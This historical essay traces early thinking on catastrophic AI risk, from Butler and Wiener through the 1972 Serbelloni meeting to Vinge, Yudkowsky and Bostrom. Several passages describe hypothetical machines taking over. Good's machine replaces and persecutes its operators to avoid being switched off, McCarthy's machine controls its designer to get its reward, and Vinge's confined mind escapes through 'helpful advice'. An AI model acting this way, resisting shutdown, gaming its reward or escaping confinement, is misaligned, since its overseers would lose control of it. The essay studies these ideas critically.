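# How early researchers came to treat catastrophic AI risk as a serious concern

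## Who were the early researchers, and what exactly did they fear?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes civilisation-scale harm, including human extinction. A few founders of computing raised this possibility in the 1950s and 1960s. From about 2000 a handful of philosophers and self-taught writers made it their main work, and during the 2010s some of the scientists who build AI systems joined them. Governments now commission reports on the subject. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) traces the worry back to the mathematicians Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. It also finds that some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

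### The terms

Bengio and colleagues use "artificial intelligence" (AI) for machine-based systems that can do tasks which typically require human intelligence, such as writing text. Chess programs and chatbots both qualify. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, however it is built. Good described much the same thing in 1965 as an "ultraintelligent machine".

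Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Burden and colleagues allow for the intentions of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so an AI that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned with the dictator.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable. A genocide is local and, for the people it destroys, terminal. Existential risks are the worst kind of catastrophic risk because they are both global and terminal. They would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the obvious case, but a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also count, even if everyone lived through it. A war that killed a billion people but left survivors able to rebuild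 would be catastrophic but not existential.

Bostrom also held that a risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because nobody could yet be sure. On this view, a person can be right to take a danger seriously even if it later proves impossible, which matters when judging forecasts from 1965 or 2002.

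### Two different fears

The early researchers feared two things that are easy to confuse. One was loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. In an example from Bostrom's 2002 paper, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. This happens because the machine's designers gave it a goal that left out everything else they cared about, and it doesn't require the machine to hate anyone or malfunction.

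Bengio and colleagues distinguish this active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that they stop exercising control themselves. The early literature is mostly about the active kind.

The other fear is power concentration, in which a person, company or state uses AI to gain power that nobody else can check. The same paper describes a scenario in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. The machine does exactly what the group asks and becomes powerful enough to take over the world. The group then forms a world government, and from then on the future reflects the peculiar values of the machine's owners or designers.

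So successful alignment would prevent the calculator disaster, but it would not by itself prevent the tyranny and might even make it easier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, since AI can shift power among people while behaving as its operators intend. It adds that concentrated power is not yet a catastrophe, and that one must also explain how it becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. People who discuss the subject loosely often skip this explanation. In Bostrom's scenario, the explanation is that the regime is stable and backed by a superintelligence.

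The field of AI safety has not given the two fears equal weight. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that people in the field often describe its purpose as preventing catastrophes from future systems. They list the private concentration of power and resources, along with bias and privacy, among the topics the field tends to treat as marginal, and they argue that the field should cover all of these harms.

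### Who counts as early

The start of 2023 is a sensible cut-off for "early". That year brought a widely publicised open letter calling for a pause in AI development and the first international summit on AI safety, and after that, anyone in the field who voiced the concern was one of many. Writers of fiction and satire raised it much earlier (Samuel Butler called for war on the machines in 1863), but this section covers people who worked on computers or on the theory of what computers might become.

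Computing pioneers of the 1950s to the 1970s mentioned in passing the danger that machines might escape human direction. Turing, Good and Wiener all wrote about it, but none of them made preventing it his life's work. In 1972, participants at a meeting at Serbelloni in Italy discussed the social effects of machine intelligence.

A few people treated catastrophic AI risk as a serious concern between about 2000 and 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The small non-profit set out to build a benevolent superintelligence and later turned to the dangers of building one. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study the largest questions about humanity's prospects, including extinction. It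 closed in April 2024, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

Two wider communities grew up around these institutes. The rationalist community, a network of readers and writers around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, wanted to reason better and discussed AI risk well before most academics did. Effective altruism, a movement that took shape between about 2009 and 2011, uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of doing good. Parts of it came to treat existential risk as a moral priority. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that critics object that the field's ties to both communities made it ideologically uniform.

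Machine-learning researchers, who trained AI systems for a living, came last, and some of them took up the concern in the years before 2023. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as the step that turned the philosophers' worries into a technical agenda. One of the five problems in the 2016 paper was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

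The roboticist Hans Moravec and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge were also important figures. They wrote in the 1980s and 1990s, after the pioneers and before there was any institute to join.

The dates below come mostly from *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology.

- 1951: Turing writes "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory".
- 1960: Wiener publishes "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation".
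- 1965: Good writes "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine".
- 1993: Vinge publishes "The Coming Technological Singularity".
- 2000: Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute.
- 2005: Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found the AI company OpenAI.
- 2016: Dario Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
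- 2021: Dario and Daniela Amodei, with other former OpenAI staff, found the AI company Anthropic.
- 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter, and governments meet at Bletchley Park.

### Mentioning, believing, acting

The people on a list like this did not necessarily hold the same view. Some may have mentioned a danger they didn't believe in, and some who did believe in it may not have changed their work because of it.

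In 1951, Turing wrote that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", and he cited Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that the piece appeared only after his death. The remark gives little sense of how likely he thought this was or how much it troubled him, and he spent his last years largely on mathematical biology.

Good left more evidence of his views. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a chronology of early ideas that appeared on LessWrong in 2012, quotes a 1970 paper in which he argued that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon deserved attention, because its effects would be enormous. He hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980 and wanted somebody to start an association for the purpose. This is decent evidence of what he believed, though the belief was more about the stakes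 than the probability. It is weaker evidence that he acted on that belief, since calling for an association takes much less effort than running one.

In 1988 Moravec wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but he still recommended building them. He asked why anyone should rush to do so, and answered that a culture has very little choice if it wants to survive. Sooner or later, he argued, a deadly virus or an asteroid would come, and a more capable civilisation would stand a better chance against it.

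The Singularity Institute's stated mission in 2000 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so its founding date doesn't show when fear of AI changed anyone's career. Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when the institute turned from hastening advanced AI to making it safe.

It is easier to tell that Bostrom was serious. In 2002 he thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster, from all causes, below 25%. Three years later he was running an institute on such questions. Numerical estimates, resignations, donations and changes of research topic help show whether someone held a conviction or just made a striking remark.

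### Which evidence to trust

Much of this history comes from memoirs, interviews and retrospective articles, but a paper or email from 2003 is better evidence of what someone believed in 2003. People looking back know that AI became powerful and that concern about its risks became respectable. They now get credit for having worried early, and some may be embarrassed that they laughed at the concern or spent years trying to build what they later warned against. Interviewers also seek out people whose views came to matter, rather than those who worried for a year and then lost interest.

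People misremember even when they have no motive to distort the record. *AI Risk & Opportunity* said that posts from before 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, where futurists had debated many of these ideas, were private. A reader then found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the public archive, and the author conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. Later histories make similar mistakes. Burden and colleagues and the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* both date the Singularity Institute's change of name to 2012, but the institute announced its new name on 30 January 2013 (MIRI 2013). The confusion probably arose because the institute had agreed to give up its old name in December 2012, when it sold its annual conference. The two online timelines also disagree about who started Overcoming Bias, with one crediting the economist Robin Hanson and the other Yudkowsky.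 Since accounts get even simple facts like these wrong, recollections of how worried someone felt deserve even more caution.

Some participants acknowledge the problem. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) describes his account of the institute as an oral history that "will not be unbiased, nor complete".

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, ranked the ways in which intelligent life might come to a sudden end, roughly by probability. Badly programmed superintelligence came only fourth, after misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might all be living.

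Documents from the time are also imperfect evidence. An institute's mission statement is partly an appeal to donors, and a scientist with an unpopular opinion may not publish it. If the scientist left no letters or emails either, a later interview may be the only evidence of that opinion. The interview is more credible if the speaker admits something unflattering, and less so if it makes the speaker seem to have predicted what happened.

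Genuine quotations can still mislead because someone chose them. When *AI Risk & Opportunity* appeared, one reader complained that its quotations were cherry-picked and left out the many qualified people who doubted the idea. The author asked in reply for criticism published before 1993, the year his chronology stopped. The reader answered that people rarely write rebuttals of an idea before it becomes popular. That seems right, so a shortage of early rebuttals is poor evidence that early scientists agreed.

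## Did the founders of computing and AI see the danger?

Some of the founders saw a danger and argued about it in public. Norbert Wiener published a warning in the journal *Science* in May 1960, and that September the journal printed a rebuttal by Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM.

Samuel Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good all gave early warnings, but they worried about different things and differed even more in how far they thought the problem through. Later researchers tend to present the early warners as a single tradition. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the harms AI could do to society, adds Butler to the usual list of Turing, Wiener and Good.

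### Butler and Turing

In June 1863 a New Zealand newspaper, *The Press*, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter Samuel Butler had signed "Cellarius". *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that Butler got hold of *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in the colony. In the letter he applied Darwin's theory to machinery. He argued that people kept the machines that served them best, which did for machines what natural selection did for animals. Because each improvement also gave machines more power to regulate themselves, he concluded that people were creating their own successors.

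Butler described a passive loss of control, in which machines attack no one and control passes to them slowly as more and more people spend their lives tending machinery. He expected people to become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and to be treated well because the machines would need humans to repair them and build new ones. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added that anyone who thought this impossible had admitted that human servitude had already begun.

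It's hard to know how much of this Butler meant. He joked about courtship between steam engines and offered the subject "gratis" to the local Philosophical Society. The letter is poor evidence that anybody was afraid of machines in 1863. It matters because Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, and Wiener at least took him quite seriously.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) said he expected machines to take control because of speed. Once machines began to think, he said, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

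*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning that Turing gave in the same year. He supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments", but thought that even then we would "as a species, feel greatly humbled". He called this a new danger that could give us anxiety. The blow to human pride was therefore part of what troubled him. He did not explain in either passage what the machines would do once they had control, or why turning off the power would work.

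### Wiener on machines that do what people ask

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) set out to refute the popular belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them. He complained that people who believed this also assumed they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

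Wiener's main counterexample was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). A simple game-playing program scores each possible move by adding up quantities such as the value of the pieces and their freedom to move, each with a fixed weight. The IBM program learned by reviewing its past play between games, working out which weights would have been associated with winning, and using them in later games. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

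Wiener saw two dangers in this. One was that people might understand a machine only after it had finished its task and done the damage, even if they could eventually understand any machine they were able to build. He compared this to ataxia, a nervous disease in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he does not sense where his limbs are. In the same way, people might have the off switch within reach and not know when to use it. Turing had not addressed this difficulty in his remark about the power supply.

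The other danger Wiener described was a badly chosen purpose. If a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, its owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped. Wiener's more serious example was nuclear war. Fighting enough real nuclear wars to train a machine would probably wipe out humanity, so the military would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the nation. He wrote that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

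Wiener's points about speed and purpose do not require a machine that is smarter than people. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report, he said that machines would not learn more than man for a long time, "if ever". He thought the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", meaning people's readiness to leave decisions to a gadget. He did say in 1960 that greater intelligence would make things worse, because a slave cannot be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. But he supported this only with a remark about clever Greek slaves in Rome, whereas he worked out the other two points in some detail.

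Wiener had held these views for at least a decade. In 1949 *The New York Times* asked him for an essay on the machine age and then turned down his drafts. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, which makes fun of such fears, quotes one draft, in which he wrote that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask".

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, who had written the checkers program, thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from it. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he replied, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out that someone has not put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer has specified.

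Samuel's reply answers the fear that a computer will turn hostile on its own, but Wiener was warning about a different danger. The machine in his bottle factory has no will and follows its owner's instruction to the letter. "Subsidiary intentions" is a fair name for what goes wrong when it does. If a programmer tells a machine to win a war game, and sacrificing the country is a way to win, the sacrifice follows from the programmer's own intention and rules, but it is no less harmful. The claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in has a similar weakness. The weights in Samuel's checkers program did follow from his code and the games it had played, but he needed the program to learn them because he did not know in advance what they should be.

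Samuel had a better argument, which *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported in *Fortune* magazine. He held that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine ends up with. If so, people can't build a machine they don't understand, and their power to control machines will grow as fast as their power to make them, which would largely remove Wiener's worry.

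Samuel allowed one apparent exception. Some researchers were building machines modelled on the brain, with connections that grew stronger when they led to success. One was the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which learned to recognise letters and numbers. Samuel conceded that this approach might, in theory, produce something that acted independently of people. But he put the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain at about the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that the parts alone would cost more than a quintillion dollars, even at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. His sum is wrong, because he gave the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which would cost about $10.5 billion at those prices.

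Nobody has copied the brain cell by cell, so Samuel was right about that. But AI researchers did eventually turn to neural networks, which adjust their own connections. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, notes that these networks largely replaced the symbolic methods of the 1970s, in which people wrote out the rules. The approach Samuel treated as a remote exception is now the normal way to build AI. Because people can train a neural network without understanding what it has learned, his argument that understanding must come first no longer holds.

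Samuel never changed his mind about the danger. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in comments on one of Wiener's essays from 1952, Samuel (1981) praised the essay as level-headed but complained that Wiener had afterwards developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". That account can't be right, because Wiener had already given much the same warning in 1949. Samuel was probably sincere, though. He had worked for IBM, which had computers to sell, but he still thought the fears "largely unjustified" in 1981, when he was writing from Stanford long after leaving the company.

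### Good and the docile machine

Good was a statistician who broke codes at Bletchley Park during the war. People remember *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) for his suggestion that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Much of the paper is about how to build such a machine, particularly how the brain stores memories and meanings.

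Gizmodo points out that people who quote Good's paper usually leave out its opening claim that the "survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". They also usually leave out the condition in his famous line about the last invention that man need ever make. The machine would be the last only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's condition that the machine tell us how to control it is nearly circular, because a machine that gives honest and useful advice on this is already under control in the way that matters most. On a kinder reading, he may have meant that a machine could be cooperative enough at first to help people secure its more powerful successors. Someone would still have to make the first machine cooperative, and he did not explain how.

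Good was aware of the stakes. *AI Risk & Opportunity* records that he wrote in 1959 that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Yet in 1962 he treated the subject almost lightheartedly. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he guessed that it would all happen in 1978. He wanted a single machine under United Nations control, to prevent conflict between rival machines. If America and Russia each built one first, he presumed that the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge. He said that the machines would have to be properly "motivated" and remarked that homing missiles already behave as if they had motives, but he did not take the subject further.

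In the 1970 paper in which he asked somebody to start an association, Good also explained why people could not rely on Turing's 1951 suggestion of switching off the power. The machine could recommend that its operators be older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

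### Five days at Villa Serbelloni

Donald Michie, a close friend of Good's from Bletchley Park, ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh. In 1970 he began asking the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a conference on what he then called "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence worker". The conference took place from 11 to 15 June 1972 at the foundation's villa on Lake Como. Powell has reconstructed it from the archives.

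Ten men took part: Michie, John McCarthy and Cordell Green of Stanford, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox, Peter Will of IBM, Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife Jean, a psychologist, also came, but the villa's director, William Olson, classed her with the other wives as a "non-conferee". Olson thought the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers". Michie had put Good's ultraintelligence paper on the reading list.

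Green's outline of the topics survives, and it covers both loss of control and the concentration of power. The group discussed "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems" and a loss of freedom as people handed decisions to machines. They also listed "aids for political megalomaniacs", new techniques for watching, persuading and coercing the public, and "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". Michie handed out a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last, which asked among other things whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over". (He later put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists.)

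They also suggested that the state might monitor and control access to large databases to guard against the megalomaniacs. To address loss of control, they proposed research on "program-understanding-programs", a fair description of some of what AI safety researchers do now.

They then put the matter off. They all signed a conclusion that the field was having "increasingly important social consequences", but that machine intelligence needed more time to develop "to any significant degree". They did not commit to further work. Michie asked for £4,000 to fund a two-year study, although Balfour had warned him that the others showed "rather little support" for one. He then tried to hold a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he could not find enough money or people.

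### McCarthy's eleven points

McCarthy had organised the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. On 21 April 1972, seven weeks before the conference, he sent Michie a letter setting out, in eleven numbered points, the position he would argue there. The letter is the clearest evidence of how a leading AI researcher of the time reasoned about the danger.

He said that people could probably make programs more intelligent than humans in every way. He did not know whether it might take five years or five hundred, because the fundamental discoveries were still missing and might need another Newton or Einstein. He also said that robots and people would probably never live as equals, since a machine that matched a man would become far more intelligent "with just the next generation computer".

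McCarthy's fourth and fifth points were reassuring. He thought machines were unlikely to develop human goals such as freedom or power, because somebody would have to take the trouble to program them in. It would be easier and better to have machines advise people on how to reach a goal within set limits. People could devise adequate safeguards, and with AI's help they would understand the consequences of their choices better than they already did. In his sixth point, he called AI's effect on human motivation the largest unknown. He wondered whether people would still want to do anything if machines could discover everything.

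McCarthy wrote that a lot depended on how people achieved AI. He favoured working out the nature of intelligence first and then programming it. He said the alternative, a system that improved itself in ways no human understood, might be dangerous without precautions. If its designer rewarded the machine by pressing a button, for example, it might find it easier to get the button pressed "by controlling him than by catering to his whims". He added that efforts of this kind at the time were "too primitive to be dangerous".

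In point nine he concluded that policy could wait, because by the time people understood AI well enough to produce it, they would know much more about the options and could ask the machine what to do. He saw no case for holding back AI in science while humanity had urgent problems to solve. His tenth point was that near-future AI would matter less than the home computer terminal. Finally, he told Michie that he doubted the conference was worth holding and that they might "just waste each other's time."

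Most of these points are sensible individually, but some conflict with each other. In point four, McCarthy treated a desire for power as a human quirk that machines would lack unless someone put it there. In point eight, he described a machine without that quirk that still seeks power over its designer, because this is the easiest way to get its reward. The advice to wait also conflicts with point three. If machines far surpass people within one computer generation, there may be very little time between learning how to build one and having to live with it. Waiting is also safe only if understanding comes before the machine does. That holds for the method McCarthy favoured but not for the one he called dangerous, which is closer to the one that succeeded. Asking the machine for advice involves the same circular reasoning as Good's docile machine.

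McCarthy saw much of what later writers would worry about, including a version of what the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called reward hacking. But he thought the dangerous way of building AI was unlikely to work.

### Weizenbaum's different complaint

Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked his colleagues on other grounds. In a 1972 article that Michie also put on the Serbelloni reading list, he objected to the habit of relying on computer scientists to protect the public from computers. He wanted "human answers" to human questions, and he worried about what computers would do to people's image of themselves. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he condemned AI researchers for failing to ask how their work affected humanity and labelled them the "artificial intelligentsia". He thought people should not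 hand certain decisions to a computer, however well it performed.

Weizenbaum thought ordinary computers could cause harm if people gave them the wrong jobs or began to think of themselves as machines. He was not warning that a superhuman machine would escape, and an AI perfectly aligned with its owner's wishes would not answer his objection.

Colleagues took Weizenbaum's book as an attack on the field. McCarthy and Michie both reviewed it, and Powell describes such reviews as a defence of the discipline. Michie, who had done more than any of the others to get them talking about the social effects of AI, wrote that a committed scientist would react against "Weizenbaum's demagogy", because reason and technology were on balance forces for good. Powell argues that Weizenbaum and the Serbelloni group had a good deal in common, such as a fear of programs that nobody could understand, though historians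 have tended to cast him as a lone heretic. Powell seems right about their worries, but they drew opposite conclusions about whether more AI research would help.

### Why nobody took it up

By 1972, people had written down most of the basic worry, but no research followed. The machines were too weak to be dangerous, which explains the lack of experiments but not the lack of theory. Good's argument about the power switch required no equipment, and the people who took up the subject around 2000 had no dangerous machine to study either.

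Funding is another possible reason the subject died, though it more plausibly explains a change in the conference's agenda. In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill submitted a report on British AI research that was especially critical of Michie's work, and Michie knew before the conference that it would cost him funding. His plan of April 1971 had listed only threats, including unemployment and military dangers. By the time the group met, the agenda also included benefits, and Powell suggests that the Lighthill affair may be the reason. But Michie, who had the most to lose, was the one who kept trying to revive the subject. McCarthy's work in California wasn't at risk, and his letter doesn't mention funding.

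Powell goes further and calls it disingenuous of the group to claim that 1972 was "too early" to speculate. She attributes the claim partly to the threat to their funding and partly to the participants' own confident, politically coloured expectations of the future. She has a point, since they had just spent five days speculating and had used a questionnaire to do so. But she attributes the remark that it was "too early to speculate" to McCarthy, and her footnote cites a 2016 book by Margaret Boden. On the same page, Boden states that McCarthy refused to attend, which Powell herself corrects. In his letter McCarthy speculated freely, and said only that *policy* could wait. A person can honestly believe both that a danger is imaginable and that it is too soon to legislate. Balfour, a banker with no AI laboratory to protect, also doubted that the time was right. The evidence supports the milder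 charge that these men held a convenient belief and did not examine it very hard.

The best explanation for why the founders waited seems to be their belief that understanding would arrive in time. Samuel thought people could not build what they did not understand. McCarthy expected to know much more by the time it mattered, and both he and Good hoped to get advice from the machine. This belief gave even someone who took the danger seriously a reason to wait, which weak computers and nervous funders did not. It also appears in what they wrote at the time, so the evidence for it does not depend on anyone's memory.

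Willing researchers had little to work on, which can't have helped. Wiener had asked scientists to use their imaginations, and Good had asked for an association, but the "program-understanding-programs" were almost the only attempt to turn the worry into a problem that a student could work on. By the mid-1970s, Michie corresponded about the social effects of machine intelligence mainly with Balfour, the banker.

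## How did people who wanted superintelligence come to fear it?

The people who revived the subject in the 1990s wanted machines smarter than themselves, and some wanted them as soon as possible. They were transhumanists, who hope to use technology to extend human life and ability far beyond their present limits. Many argued on the email list of the Extropians, a group that followed the philosopher Max More and saw ageing and death as engineering problems.

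Some transhumanists also expected a more intelligent being to be more moral. It's hard to tell how common this belief was on the list, but Yudkowsky held it, and it kept him from seeing any danger in the machine he wanted to build.

### Vinge's thirty years

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *History of AI Risk Thought*, pedrochaves credits him with popularizing Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and prompting discussion of it among the Extropians.

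In March 1993 Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. This intelligence might come from AI, large computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or biology. He called the event the Singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point. He also considered that it might never happen, for instance if single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed.

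Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his own idea. Eric Drexler, the best-known theorist of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), thought that people could confine a superhuman machine and still use its answers. Vinge disagreed, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, and eventually the prisoner would think of "helpful advice" that would also set him free. Vinge argued that building rules into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would build the less restricted kind. He thought competition would also defeat a legal ban.

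The prisoner in this story wants to get out because he is human. Vinge did not explain why a machine would want to escape, and McCarthy had told Michie in 1972 that it probably wouldn't unless somebody programmed it to.

Vinge thought the outcome might be "pretty bad". Humanity might die out, or superhuman beings might treat people as people treat animals, which he thought could be worse. He admitted he would be more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. But he did not ask anyone to stop. He recommended more work on combining people with computers, such as letting mixed teams enter chess tournaments, because he thought this was an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone.

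### "As fast as possible"

Yudkowsky came across a book by Vinge in a library. He recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a September 1998 post to the Extropians list, that one sentence about the singularity had settled how he would spend the rest of his life. On 18 November 1996, when he was 17, he told the list about an essay he had written a few months after finding the book. He announced in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996) that the essay included the interim meaning of life, "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

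In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed reaching superintelligence by building a "seed AI". The program would start out less intelligent than a person and use each improvement to redesign itself further, until it could "decide what to do next". He wanted it finished by 2010, preferably by 2005, but neither date was met. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out the human race, and he wrote that "to avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology".

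Yudkowsky defined failure as the destruction of all intelligent life in the solar system. A war that killed billions "would probably count as at least a partial failure". He was ready to evade regulation if he could not prevent it, and to move the programming to Australia or even China if American law was too inconvenient. In the easiest scenario he could imagine, politicians would not interfere, and the companies that supplied the supercomputers would either believe in the project or deliberately ignore what it was doing.

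He also proposed a non-profit to pay for the work. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding of the Singularity Institute to 27 July 2000. When the institute gained tax-exempt status, Yudkowsky said in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the Singularity.

### The premise he gave up

In September 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of autobiographical posts on Overcoming Bias (now on LessWrong) about the reasoning of a younger self he calls "Eliezer1997". In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructs an argument that building a superintelligence must be the right thing to do.

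The argument starts from the question of whether life has any meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero. Suppose the chance that life has meaning is *p*, and an action would be worth *V* if it does. The expected value of the action is then *p* × *V*, because the action is worth zero otherwise. As long as *p* is above zero, the action with the highest *V* is best. On this argument, people should therefore act as if life has a meaning. Since philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to work out what that meaning was, the argument concluded that people should build a superintelligence to find out.

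The young Yudkowsky also answered people who feared that the machine would kill everybody. If it did, he argued, then either killing everybody was right or nothing was right, and if nothing was right, building the machine was not wrong either.

This answer depends on a premise that he did not notice at the time. He assumed that any mind that worked out what it *should* do would be bound to do it, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would find the right morality and follow it. Without that premise there is another possibility, which is that killing everybody is wrong and the machine does it anyway, because nothing in its design makes it care. (Bostrom later named the claim that intelligence and goals can come apart in this way the orthogonality thesis.)

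Yudkowsky's first doubt was small. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls wondering in 2000 whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and would presumably rather not die, and he didn't want to take Atkins's money for a project that ignored this preference. He still believed that a superintelligence would probably discover what was right, but he began to work out a backup morality that programmers could write into the machine in case it didn't. He says this was the first time he had thought about machine morality in technical detail.

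### *Creating Friendly AI*

The backup plan grew into a nearly book-length document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. In it, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however powerful it becomes. He called AI an existential risk and quoted Bostrom's definition of the term from a paper published in 2002, which he had presumably seen in draft.

He told designers to plan for bad conditions by assuming that an AI could become superintelligent within weeks or hours, that it could hide its thoughts from them, and that nobody could shut down the first version if it went wrong. He also expected the first such AI to have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world.

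Yet he was still optimistic about the problem. He predicted that making an AI Friendly would take less than a tenth of the programming effort needed for the rest of it. He believed that humans abuse power because they evolved a tendency to, and that a mind without this history would not have that tendency, so he saw no good reason for a Friendly AI not to race to superintelligence "at maximum speed". He no longer relied on intelligence to make a machine want to be good, but he thought an intelligent machine that already wanted to be good would work out most of how to do it. If the programmers made mistakes, even in their moral philosophy, he hoped the AI would find and correct them.

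Yudkowsky considered a disaster much like the solar-system calculator in Bostrom's 2002 paper. He argued that the story is alarming only because everyone who hears it already knows that the behaviour is unfriendly. An AI that fully understood how people make such judgements might not need any special restrictions. But an AI could understand a judgement without caring about it, as a skilled con man does. Yudkowsky knew that the AI would have to *want* to learn Friendliness, and treated this as a separate problem, which he thought was probably easier than making the AI able to learn.

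### What changed in 2002

Yudkowsky dates the end of his old view to late 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he says, with some embarrassment, that the change came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The story involved a physical effect that made a particular outcome happen by constraining the events that led up to it. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and this effect, which was neither, helped him see what they had in common. All three push the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process.

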